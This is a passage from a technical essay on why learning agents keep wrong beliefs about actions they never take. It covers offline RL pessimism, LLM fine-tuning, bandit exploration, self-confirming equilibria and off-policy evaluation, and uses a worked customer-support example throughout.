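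If a new policy chooses each of the three actions a third of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the estimate for asking rises from 70% to about 76%, and the estimate for refunding falls from 80% to about 57%. Asking now ranks above refunding, although the log contains 1,000 refunds and they did better than the questions. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.034 would reverse the order. For closing an account, $\beta$ is zero, so the squared term vanishes and nothing offsets the penalty. A table entry for closing therefore falls for as long as training continues, whether closing would resolve every ticket or none.

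Conservative Q-learning prevents the runaway estimates. Kumar and colleagues compared the predicted value of each learned policy with its actual return. On one Hopper dataset, a method that takes the lower of two networks' estimates overestimated the return by about 26 trillion, while conservative Q-learning underestimated it by 7.5. Conservative Q-learning also earned two to five times the return of earlier methods on many tasks, especially those with data from a mixture of policies. But it guarantees a lower bound only on a policy's average value, so its estimate for an individual action can still be too high. The proofs also assume, for simplicity, that the log contains every action in every logged state, and this assumption doesn't hold for closing accounts.

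Other versions scale the penalty by how much several models disagree. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses two value networks and subtracts half the difference between their estimates from the average. The two linear models above put closing at 90% and 60%, so this rule gives 75% minus 15 points, or 60%. If both models had used the first coding, both would have given 90% and the penalty would have been zero. Disagreement can reveal a lack of evidence only if the models make different estimates where they have no data.

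A fair defence of pessimism is that the aim is a good policy, and an agent that avoids actions it has no evidence about will often do better than one that trusts its guesses. That is a sound reason to act as if closing accounts were bad, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate. In a toy example from *Penalizing Infeasible Actions*, a point's true value is proportional to its distance from the centre, and the network is trained only on points within 0.5 of it. The paper's recommended adjustments make the predictions decrease outside that circle, and the paper counts this as success, although the true values there are higher than any in the data.

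Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show how the rule can make an agent miss a better action. In their example, a slot machine has two arms, and the log covers only the first, which pays out half the time. They fitted a group of models whose estimates varied about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. An agent with a large enough penalty on this uncertainty always pulled the first arm, whatever the second would have paid. An agent without the penalty tried the second arm briefly once deployed, then kept to whichever arm did better. Compared with the penalized agent, it earned slightly less when the second arm was worse and much more when it was better. This advantage depended on outcomes observed after deployment, which a supervisor with only the log doesn't have.

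*Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to be more selective by separating unlogged actions into beneficial and detrimental ones and treating them differently. In one analysis, it finds that the actions it labels beneficial have higher estimated values. But those estimates come from a network trained on the same log, so the finding shows that the two parts of the method agree, not that the actions would have gone well.

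Pessimism makes low forecasts ambiguous to someone auditing the agent's beliefs. If the agent forecasts a 10% chance that closing an account will succeed, closures may have failed nine times in ten, or there may have been no closures and a strong penalty lowered the forecast.

### Imitation and sampled attempts in language-model agents

Language models acquire beliefs about actions in several stages. The first, *pretraining* on large amounts of text, is the only one that might give a support model evidence about closing accounts. People have written about what happened when other companies closed customers' accounts. These are real outcomes of the action the model never took, but they involve different customers and firms, so the model's forecast depends on an untested assumption that those cases resemble the tickets in the log.

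Next, developers usually fine-tune the model to imitate recorded runs by a person or a stronger model. The loss on each decision is $-\log\pi(a\mid x)$, where $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated action. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising this one lowers the others. Imitation therefore trains how often the model chooses rejected actions, but not what it expects from them. For example, the training signal is the same whether a demonstrator avoids refunds because they fail or because a manager forbids them.

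The recorded runs also contain the environment's response to each action, such as the text a terminal prints after a command. Standard fine-tuning leaves these responses out of the loss. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of leaving them out, using 50,000 recorded terminal sessions in which the responses made up about 45% of the text. After training only on the actions, the model predicted terminal output worse than it had before fine-tuning. Including the responses in the loss prevented this and required no extra data.

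The benefit for the agent's performance appeared after a further round of reinforcement learning. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the added training raised the chance of solving a terminal task in one attempt from 5.6% to 7.2%. In a larger model, it lowered this chance from 12.3% to 11.0% but raised the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%. However, the added training changes the model's forecasts for rejected commands only through the shared parameters.

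Reinforcement learning goes further, because the model tries things. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, a method that runs the model several times on the same task (16 in their case) and compares the results. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, write the loss that such methods share as

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

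where $h_t$ is the history so far and $A_t$, the *advantage*, measures how much better the attempt did than expected. In GRPO, the expectation comes from the average of the group.

Suppose the support agent attempts a practice ticket 16 times from the same starting point, with its usual action probabilities. On average it will try a refund in 1.6 of the attempts, and in about 19% of such groups it won't try one at all. When a group does include a refund, the developers get outcomes for two different actions from the same starting point, which the original log never had. The agent will never close an account, because it gives that action zero probability. The attempts also diverge after the first action, so a choice made in the fifth message of one conversation may have no counterpart in the other 15 unless someone copies the environment at that point and runs the alternative from there.

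This loss doesn't train the model to forecast outcomes, even for the sampled actions. If two refunds succeed and half the questions fail, refunds become more likely, but no term in the loss compares what the model expected from a refund with what happened. Lu and colleagues add such a term by training the same model to predict the next observation after each of its own actions. A small model's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, rose from 70.0% to 77.9%.

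Lu and colleagues apply the extra loss mainly where the model was uncertain which action to take, because they expect those results to be the most informative. This favours decisions with serious alternatives, but the training label still concerns only the action taken. They also reduce the penalty for words the model gave a low probability, because many of these are random codes or product names that nobody could predict. For a word with a probability of 1%, the training signal is 100 times weaker than under the usual loss. The same reduction applies to real consequences that the model gave a very low probability, which might slow the correction of its least accurate beliefs.

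Predicting everything the environment returns isn't always helpful either. *Model What Matters* (2026) reports that ECHO, a method that adds full next-observation prediction to reinforcement learning, sometimes does worse than reinforcement learning alone. In one such case, from Zhang and colleagues, the larger model after action-only fine-tuning had a single-attempt success rate of 9.6% with ECHO and 12.3% with plain GRPO. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) objects that such targets depend on what the environment happens to reveal, and instead bases the training target on what the model is uncertain about. This improved success rates by up to about six points in each of two environments. Training on a better question about closing accounts would still require an answer, which the model's own runs don't contain.

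### Adding an explicit belief head

A *belief head* is a separate output that states a forecast for every option before the agent acts. It makes the forecasts visible and gives the agent's training a term for consequences, which imitation and plain reinforcement learning lack. But its labels come from the same log, so the developers can still score only one of the three forecasts on each ticket.

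Developers make matters worse if they fill in the other two labels by treating every missing outcome as a failure. The head then learns that questions resolve 63% of tickets (6,300 out of 10,000), refunds 8% and closures none. The refund figure now measures how rarely the agent gave refunds. If the developers use the head's own forecast as the label instead, the error $y-b$ is zero and the forecast doesn't change.

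The head's forecast for closing accounts is arbitrary and depends on how the head is designed. If each action has its own weights, the weights for closing keep their initial values, much as in the table, although the forecast may drift as the layers underneath change. If the head takes a description of the action as input, it extrapolates from questions and refunds, as the linear models did. In either case, testing on tickets held back from training won't reveal the error, because those tickets contain no closures.

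## Wrong beliefs that experience never corrects

A deployed agent keeps producing outcomes, but these may never correct a forecast that training left wrong. Suppose the support agent starts with the table it learned from the log: 70% for asking a question, 80% for refunding, and the programmer's initial 50% for closing the account. It always takes the action with the highest forecast and then updates that forecast. If closing would in fact resolve 90% of tickets, the agent won't find out as long as refunds or questions keep doing better than 50%, because it will never close an account and its forecast for closing will stay at 50%.

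The general argument has three premises:

1. An agent avoids an action if it expects less from it than from another one.
2. An action that the agent avoids produces no outcomes.
3. Without outcomes, the agent doesn't revise its belief about the action.

If all three conditions hold, a false belief can last forever, provided it is pessimistic enough to stop the agent from trying the action. A forecast of 85% for closing accounts would also be too low, but it is higher than the 80% for refunds, so the agent would close accounts and discover the error.

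### Two options, each tried once

The false belief doesn't have to come from a programmer's guess, because bad luck can produce one too. Imagine an agent with two options whose true success rates are 60% and 90%. It tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher observed average. There are four ways to start:

| Better option | Worse option | Probability | What the agent does next |
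|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | Picks at random (tie at 100%) |
| Works | Fails | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% | Uses the better option from then on |
| Fails | Works | 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% | Uses the worse option from then on |
| Fails | Fails | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% | Picks at random (tie at 0%) |

In 6% of runs, the better option fails on the first try and the worse one succeeds. The better option's average is then 0%. The worse option's average stays above zero however often it fails later, because it has already succeeded once, so the agent never tries the better option again. The agent's estimate for the worse option settles at the correct 60%, but its estimate for the better one stays 90 points too low.

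The 6% is a minimum, because ties can also lead the agent to settle on the worse option. If both options fail at first, the agent picks at random until one works, then sticks with it. The worse option works first 40% of the time, which adds another 1.6% of runs, and ties at 100% add more.

Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* that this *greedy* rule can be worth the risk of getting stuck when the run is short. In the example, an agent that tried each option ten times before choosing would lose three successes in every run. Over 30 decisions, an agent stuck on the worse option loses about nine successes, but only 6% of runs get stuck, so the average loss is about half a success per run. Over 10,000 decisions, a stuck agent loses about 3,000 successes, and the average loss is 180 per run.

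Zhou and colleagues reduce the risk by adding imaginary results to each option's record. If each option started with nine successes in nine imaginary trials, the better option would still score 90% after its early failure, and the worse option would soon drop below 90%. In their experiments, greedy rules with well-chosen additions matched or beat leading algorithms that explore more.

An agent can perform well and still have many false beliefs. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) points out that when each result is either a success or a failure, the greedy rule typically discards any option that fails on its first trial. The rule still performs well over short runs with many options, because it is likely to keep some good option. Its estimates for the good options it discarded stay at zero.

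### Ways out of the loop

Curiosity defeats the first premise. A standard way to build it in is the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule, which picks the option with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the option's average so far, $n_i$ is how often the agent has tried it, $t$ is the number of decisions made and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose that after six decisions the better option has failed its only trial and the worse one has worked three times out of five. With $c=1$, the better option scores about 1.34 and the worse one 1.20, so the agent gives the better option a second chance.

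Language models don't reliably show this kind of curiosity. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model assign 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two simulated peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt gave each peer's record and pointed out that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer, often the worse one, within a few rounds and stay with it. GPT-5, released in 2025, explored more than the other two, and later models may do better still.

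In a second test, with peers at 60% and 40%, Qwen2.5-7B ended up mostly choosing the worse peer in 50% of runs. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this to 23.3%. Supplying the calculated scores reduced it to zero, so the model could use the scores but didn't reliably compute them itself.

Training for reward can make the problem worse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained small language models on choices of this kind, using imitation and reinforcement learning. The trained models earned more on average than the originals but were more prone to give up early on the best option. Even models trained to imitate the UCB rule learned greedier versions of it. The reinforcement-learning runs lasted only 50 decisions, so a model had little time to benefit from trying a rejected option again.

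The third premise fails when the agent can learn about an action without taking it. A support agent might read reports from another company that closes accounts, or infer the effect of closing accounts from related actions. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies when known relationships between options keep a greedy learner from getting stuck on a worse option. They don't if there is a "decoy", an option whose results also fit a false model in which that option is the best. The learner can then choose the decoy forever without seeing anything that contradicts the false model.

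Variety in the situations can help too. Greedy learning comes close to the best possible performance if results depend linearly on a description of the situation and the situations are diverse enough, as Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) note in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. For the support agent, this would mean that different tickets make different actions look best, so it ends up trying them all. But Banihashem and colleagues also show that some exploration may not be enough. In their model, a stream of users share their results, and each user makes several decisions and may experiment for their own benefit, yet there is still a positive chance that the group permanently abandons the better of two options.

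A change in the environment sometimes leads the agent to correct a wrong belief. If the success rates of refunds and questions both fell to 45%, the agent's forecasts for them would eventually drop below its 50% forecast for closing accounts. It would then start closing accounts and soon discover that the true rate is 90%. If refunds alone got worse, it would switch to questions instead. The agent in the two-option case can't correct its belief this way, because no average can fall below its 0% estimate. Change can also create new errors. If closing accounts used to annoy customers but no longer does, an agent that never closes them won't notice.

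### When a good policy stops learning

The loop can also trap agents that plan ahead. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) summarise the result in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*: even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the truth about demand. The optimal policy here maximises expected profit, with later profits counting for less than earlier ones. An experiment costs money now and pays off later, so at some point it may no longer be worth the cost, even though the seller could still be wrong.

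Harrison and colleagues also show that a seller can keep seeing outcomes and learn nothing from them. In one of their examples, a customer buys at price $p$ with probability $1.4-0.9p$ or $0.8-0.3p$, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so neither a sale nor a refusal helps the seller tell which formula is true. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 expects revenue of $p(1-0.5p)$ per customer, which is highest at exactly $p=1$. The seller therefore keeps charging 1, and the belief stays at 2/3. The seller earns an average of 0.50 per customer but could earn about 0.54 at a price of 0.78 if the first formula is true, or 0.53 at 1.33 if the second is.

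### Why optimism gets tested

Suppose the support agent's error is in the other direction. It starts with a forecast of 95% for closing accounts, held as firmly as if it had seen 19 successes in 20 closures, but the true rate is 40%. Closing now looks like the best action, so the agent starts closing accounts. If 40% of the closures succeed, the estimate after $n$ of them is

$$\frac{19+0.4n}{20+n}$$

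The agent's estimate falls below 80% at the eighth closure, and the agent goes back to refunds. It tested the forecast because the forecast was too high. It would not have tested a forecast of 50%, even if the true rate had been 90%. An agent that learns only from a fixed log can't test its forecasts this way.

The correction is only partial, though. After eight closures the estimate is 79%, still nearly twice the true rate, and the agent has no reason to close another account. Acting on a belief corrects it only until another action looks better. An auditor would still find a large error, although it no longer affects what the agent does.

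Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*. They argue that people and organisations can seem averse to risk and novelty simply because they repeat what has worked. Learners drop options that at first look worse than they are, and this affects risky and unfamiliar options most. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes a learner more likely to stay with a bad option.

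The bias arises even when a learner samples less after bad results rather than stopping completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and if it is negative, only one more. After a first average of +1, the expected final average is about +0.17, but after a first average of −1, it is about −0.67. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.14 instead of 0, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

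Denrell shows that this bias fades with enough further samples, so it is milder than the permanent bias in the two-option case. A learner who updates by Bayes' rule avoids it on average across all the options they might face. But in Denrell's model with normal distributions, most Bayesian learners who sample more when their first impression is good end up with estimates below the average they expected at the start.

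The same mechanism appears in studies of trust. *Hot Stove Effect*, a web page summarising this research, cites work on people who underestimate how trustworthy others are. They avoid the people they distrust, so they never discover their mistake. Friends and bosses can break this pattern by pushing someone into activities they would otherwise avoid. A manager could do the same for the support agent by ordering it to close some accounts.

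### Beliefs that fit everything the agent sees

Wrong beliefs of this kind can support everyone's behaviour in what game theorists call a *self-confirming equilibrium*. As Fudenberg and Levine define it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. However often the players repeat the game, they see nothing that contradicts what they believe.

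For example, a firm might stay out of a market because it expects the established seller to start a price war, even though the seller would have accepted the competition. Each year the firm correctly predicts that staying out will bring no trouble, but it never tests its prediction about entering. In the more familiar *Nash equilibrium*, the firm's choice would have to be the best response to what the seller would actually do.

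Stricter requirements on beliefs may not rule out such cases. Fudenberg and Levine claimed that under a condition they called consistency, along with some others, a self-confirming equilibrium leads to the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010) found a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*.

The agent stuck on the 60% option is a one-player version of this. An auditor who compared its forecasts with its outcomes would find the forecasts almost perfect, because it predicts a 60% chance of success for the only option it uses and succeeds 60% of the time.

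### The choice between 5 and 10

In the market and support desk examples, the agent can't work out the relevant facts by thinking. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, argues that an agent can keep a wrong belief in the same way even about simple arithmetic. He calls this problem "Untaken Actions are not Observable".

His agent relies on a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove them. These include statements about what a program will output. The algorithm works like a betting market. Programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if a statement turns out to be true, and the price of a contract is the statement's probability. Traders who bet well gain wealth and influence over prices. A logical inductor guarantees that no efficient trader can make unlimited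 profits while risking only a limited amount.

In each round the agent takes either 5 or 10, and its utility is the number it takes divided by 10. It chooses the action to which the market assigns the higher expected utility. It should take 10 every time, for a utility of 1, but Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which the agent settles on 5, for a utility of 0.5.

In this inductor, a single trader starts with most of the wealth. It bets that taking 5 brings 0.5, which is true, and that taking 10 brings about 0, which is false. Each bet is conditional on the action, so the bet about 10 is void if the agent takes 5. The agent relies on the market's prices and takes 5. The trader loses nothing on its accurate bet and its false bet is void, so it can make the same bets in the next round. No other trader is rich enough to correct the price.

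As the researcher Sam Eisenstat explains in a comment on the post, a trader can build such a bet from ordinary contracts. The market's expected utility for taking 10 is a ratio of two prices:

$$E(U\mid A=10)=\frac{\text{price of a contract paying } U \text{ if } A=10}{\text{price of a contract paying } 1 \text{ if } A=10}$$

Both contracts pay nothing if the agent takes 5. To hold the ratio at a low value $c$, the trader sells one numerator contract for every $c$ denominator contracts it buys, and at that ratio the sale pays for the purchase. If the agent took 10, the trader would owe 1 on each contract it had sold and receive only $c$ in return. But the low ratio stops the agent from taking 10, so the trader avoids that loss.

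Eisenstat replies that proofs can handle this case. An inductor can be required to respect basic logic and to give probability 1 to anything already proven. One can easily prove from the definition of the utility that if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1. The market's expectation for taking 10 would then have to be 1, whatever the rich trader did.

He regards the 5-and-10 problem as more of an illustration. He thinks the remaining problem concerns decisions where the agent can't prove what an action would lead to, at least with its computing power, and must generalise from experience. He expects this to require new ideas. The support agent is in this position because it can't prove how a customer would react to a closed account.

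Another commenter asked whether the market could start each decision by expecting every action to have some chance of happening. Eisenstat answered that this wouldn't make the trader lose money, because it loses money only if the actions actually happen sometimes. He was more cautious about how often such a trader would arise. Assuming that one exists is a worst-case assumption, which he thinks probably corresponds to real problems in very capable agents, though he calls that a difficult question.

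### Forced exploration

The obvious remedy is *epsilon exploration*, in which the agent takes each action with at least a small probability $\varepsilon$, whatever it expects. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which the market assigns a probability below $\varepsilon$. The rich trader then has to pay out when the agent takes 10, and the agent learns to take 10 in at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of rounds.

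It would also free the agent stuck on the 60% option. If that agent picks an option at random on 1% of decisions, it tries the better option about once every 200 decisions. Two successes raise that option's average from 0% to 67%, which will usually put it ahead of the 60% option. This would typically take several hundred decisions.

This remedy can be dangerous. If the support agent closed accounts at random on 1% of tickets, about 100 of every 10,000 customers would lose their accounts so that the agent could learn whether closing them helps. If the true success rate were 90%, the agent's estimate of it would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. Closing accounts on only 0.1% of tickets would spare 90 of those customers but raise the standard error to about 9.5 points.

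No fixed rate of exploration is low enough when an action could cause an irreversible disaster. An agent that takes a fatal action with probability 1 in 1,000 per decision has less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000 decisions. The essay *Musings on Exploration* gives launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward near the ground as examples of actions that nobody should explore. It argues that an agent should experiment only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting, and doesn't expect an irreversible trap. If it suspects a trap, it can look for other evidence, such as smaller tests, or leave the choice to a human.

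That advice is sensible, but it partly restores the loop, because an agent that wrongly believes an action is a trap won't test it. The essay acknowledges that this can happen to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that it will go to hell for departing from a fixed list of actions, it follows the list forever. The essay predicts that other evidence will expose most false traps. A commenter disagrees, describing a possible physics in which the only way to learn whether a high-energy experiment would destroy the universe is to run it.

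Garrabrant's other objection applies even when every action is safe. An agent can take an action because it judged it best or because its exploration rule told it to, and the results may differ. He changes the utility to

$$U=\frac{A+100\,P(A=5)}{1000}$$

where $A$ is the number taken and $P(A=5)$ is the probability that the market gave to the agent taking 5. An agent that reliably takes 5 gets about 0.105, and one that reliably takes 10 gets about 0.010. But the market can't tell in advance when the agent will explore, so an exploratory choice doesn't change $P(A=5)$. In any given round, taking 10 brings 0.005 more than taking 5. The agent therefore learns from its experiments to take 10, and misses the much larger reward for being predictable.

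He sees the same failure in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the opponent is trying to imitate the agent. When the agent defects at random, the opponent doesn't predict this and still cooperates, so defection looks better than cooperation. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up worse off.

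*Musings on Exploration* argues that such environments are unfair because no learner should have to succeed in a world designed to sabotage its experiments. Its example is a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge whenever someone crosses it as an experiment. Staying put is worth 0.5, a safe crossing 1 and an explosion 0. An agent that crosses only when exploring sees an explosion every time and concludes that it should never cross, although a deliberate crossing would have been safe.

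The objection is weaker against Garrabrant's example, where the reward depends on what others expect the agent to do. A support agent's customers also form expectations. If the agent refunds a random 1% of tickets, it learns how well refunds work on customers who didn't expect one. If it refunded every ticket, customers would hear about it, and some people might open tickets just to get their money back. The company would have to run that policy long enough for customers to notice before it could learn how refunds work under it.

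## Reweighting the log to estimate the results of other actions

If the support agent picked its 1,000 refund tickets at random, they are a fair sample of all 10,000 tickets in its log. We can then use their outcomes to estimate how a policy that nobody ran, such as refunding every ticket, would have performed. Using one policy's data to estimate another's performance is called *off-policy evaluation*. We assume for now that the agent did choose at random, with propensities of 0.9 for asking, 0.1 for refunding and 0 for closing, and that nothing missing from the log influenced its choices.

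The basic method counts a logged ticket more heavily if the new policy would have made the same choice more often than the old one. The *importance weight* of ticket $i$ is the ratio of the two probabilities,

$$w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_0$ is the logging policy. The *inverse-propensity* estimate of the new policy's success rate is the weighted average

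$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,y_i$$

To see why this works, take one ticket in situation $x$. The agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, and the ticket then adds its weight times its outcome to the sum. On average it adds

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,P(Y(a)=1\mid x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,P(Y(a)=1\mid x)$$

The propensities cancel, which leaves the new policy's success rate in that situation. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it would be right on average over many logs. This requires correct propensities and *overlap*, which means that every action being evaluated had a propensity above zero in the situations being evaluated. An action with zero propensity never appears in the log, so its term is missing from the sum on the left.

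For the policy "always refund", the 9,000 tickets where the agent asked a question get a weight of 0, and the 1,000 refund tickets get a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. The estimate is 800 × 10 / 10,000, or 80%. Its standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, while refunding 10,000 tickets directly would give a standard error of 0.4. A common measure of what the weighting costs is the *effective sample size*,

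$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is 1,000 here. A policy closer to the old one wastes less of the log. For a policy that flips a fair coin between asking and refunding, the weights are about 0.56 and 5, the estimate is 75% and the effective sample size is 3,600.

So far, weighting has given the same result as a plain average of the refunded tickets. The weights matter more when the agent's propensities differ between situations. In the earlier split, half the tickets are about late deliveries, and refunds work on 90% of those and 70% of the rest. Another agent refunds 18% of the late-delivery tickets and 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 tickets, it gives 900 refunds for late deliveries, of which 810 work, and 100 for other tickets, of which 70 work. The plain average is 88%. Dividing each success by the propensity of its refund gives 810/0.18 + 70/0.02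 = 8,000 successes out of 10,000, or 80%, which is the correct success rate if every ticket got a refund.

### Weighting a forecast's errors

The same trick can supervise a belief. Let $b(x)$ be the agent's forecast that a refund would succeed in situation $x$. The quantity of interest is the forecast's average squared error over all tickets, including those where the agent rejected the refund. The log contains the error only for tickets with a refund, but each of those can stand in for others like it:

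$$\hat L(b)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,a_i=\text{refund}}\frac{\big(y_i-b(x_i)\big)^2}{\pi_0(\text{refund}\mid x_i)}$$

This is unbiased for the same reason as before. A ticket enters the sum with probability $\pi_0$, and when it does we divide its error by $\pi_0$, so on average it contributes the error a refund would have revealed.

Consider two candidate beliefs about the second agent's refunds. One forecasts 90% on every ticket, and the other forecasts 80%.

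| Average squared error | Forecast of 90% | Forecast of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| On the 1,000 logged refunds, unweighted | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| On the 1,000 logged refunds, weighted | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| On all 10,000 tickets, if each had a refund | 0.170 | 0.160 |

The 90% forecast has the lower unweighted error because it is accurate for deliveries, which make up most of the logged refunds. After weighting, the error is lower for the 80% forecast, which is better across all tickets.

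Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, developed this approach for film recommendations, where people mostly rate films they expect to like. Testing it required the ratings that users hadn't given, so they used a dataset with every rating filled in and revealed about 5% of them, with high ratings more likely to appear. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films. Its true average error was 0.102 stars, but the unweighted estimate was only 0.011 because few one-star ratings were visible. Another set gave five stars to some four-star films. Its true error was 0.026, but the unweighted estimate was 0.173. The unweighted estimates ranked the two sets in the wrong order, while the weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

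Schnabel and colleagues also used the weighted error as a training loss and got better predictions, but the benefit depends on the model. A model that can fit deliveries and other tickets separately will learn 90% and 70% with or without weights, because the weights only set which tickets count more when the model can't fit both groups well. For the original support agent, every refund has the same weight of 10, so weighting doesn't change the learned forecast. The equal weights do justify using the forecast's error on the 1,000 refunds to estimate its error on all 10,000 tickets.

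### Zero for an action with no data

No ticket in the log matches the policy "always close", so every weight is 0 and the formula returns an estimated success rate of 0%. The log has no data on this policy, so the estimate is not evidence that closing accounts never works. If the company had instead coded an unresolved ticket as 1, the same formula would return a failure rate of 0%.

The average weight can reveal that the log lacks an action the policy takes. With correct propensities and full overlap, the weights average about 1, but here they average 0. The problem is less obvious for a policy that refunds 80% of tickets and closes the account on the other 20%. Refund tickets in the log get a weight of 8, so the estimate is 64% and the average weight is 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the share of the policy's decisions for which the log has no data. The true rate could be anywhere from 64%, if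 closing the account never works, to 84%, if it always does.

Bottou and colleagues turn this reasoning into two confidence intervals. The first covers the uncertainty from the limited number of records, and shrinks as the log grows. The second covers the uncertainty from choices that the old policy rarely or never made, and shrinks only if the company changes how it explores. When the second interval is wider, collecting more data under the same policy does little to reduce the overall uncertainty.

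They tested the method on Bing's advertising system by varying the score an ad needed to appear above the search results. Over five weeks, the system multiplied this threshold by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on each of 22 million result pages. They used these records to estimate how the number of ads, the number of clicks and the revenue would change if the threshold were 18% lower. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages that used the lower threshold. The second kind of interval quickly became wide outside the range covered by the random multipliers.

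The Bing result depended on deliberate randomness. A language model that always produces its most probable reply has a propensity of 1 for that reply and 0 for any other, so its log has no overlap with any policy that would sometimes reply differently. Tiny propensities are not much better than zero. An agent that closed accounts on 0.1% of tickets would satisfy the overlap condition, but its log would contain only about ten closures, each with a weight of 1,000.

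### Trading bias against variance

The standard error of 2.7 points for "always refund" is larger than necessary. About half of it comes from chance variation in how many refunds the agent gave. Had it happened to give 1,060 refunds instead of 1,000, with the same 80% success rate, the formula would have returned 84.8%. The *self-normalised* estimate avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tickets:

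$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This gives 80% in both cases, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. It also cancels some mistakes in the propensities. If the log wrongly recorded every refund's propensity as 0.05, the basic estimate would be an impossible 160%, but the self-normalised one would still be 80%. Self-normalising adds a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues explain in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* that the shared denominator also makes each ticket's contribution depend on all the others, so the estimate's reliability is harder to analyse. Their version normalises mainly among similar situations. It beat the ordinary self-normalised estimate in most of their tests where the propensities came from an imperfect model, but did worse when rewards were continuous.

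Self-normalising can give misleading estimates when overlap fails. For the policy that refunds 80% of tickets and closes the account on the rest, it divides 64% by 0.8 and returns 80%, which assumes that closing accounts works as well as refunding. Bottou and colleagues warn against self-normalising for this reason.

*Clipping* limits the largest weights so that a few rare choices can't dominate the result. Some versions cap the weights, and others, including Bottou and colleagues', set weights above the limit to zero. Capping the refund weights at 5 halves the standard error of the basic estimate to about 1.4 points, but the estimate for "always refund" falls from 80% to 40%. Half of the total weight is missing, so the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Clipping is more useful when only a small fraction of the weights are extreme.

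A third approach adds an outcome model. An outcome model $\hat m(x,a)$ can estimate the new policy's success rate without any weights, by predicting the result of each action the policy would take. It makes full use of the log, but its mistakes go straight into the answer. The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses weighted tickets to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat m(x_i,a)+w_i\big(y_i-\hat m(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

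Suppose the outcome model predicts that refunds work only 70% of the time. The first part of the formula then gives 70% for "always refund". The logged refunds did 10 points better than predicted, and weighting them by 10 raises the estimate by those 10 points, to 80%. If the model had correctly predicted 80%, the correction would average zero, even if the propensities were wrong. The estimate is therefore right on average if either the outcome model or the propensities are right. A good model also makes the corrections smaller and less noisy. With the 80% model, the standard error is 1.3 points.

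The four methods agree, apart from clipping, where the log has good coverage, and disagree where it doesn't. The doubly robust column below uses the table the outcome model learned earlier, which gives 70% for asking, 80% for refunding and the programmer's initial 50% for closing.

| Policy | Basic | Self-normalised | Weights capped at 5 | Doubly robust | Rates the log allows, ignoring sampling error |
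|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refund | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Refund 80%, close 20% | 64% | 80% | 40% | 74% | 64% to 84% |
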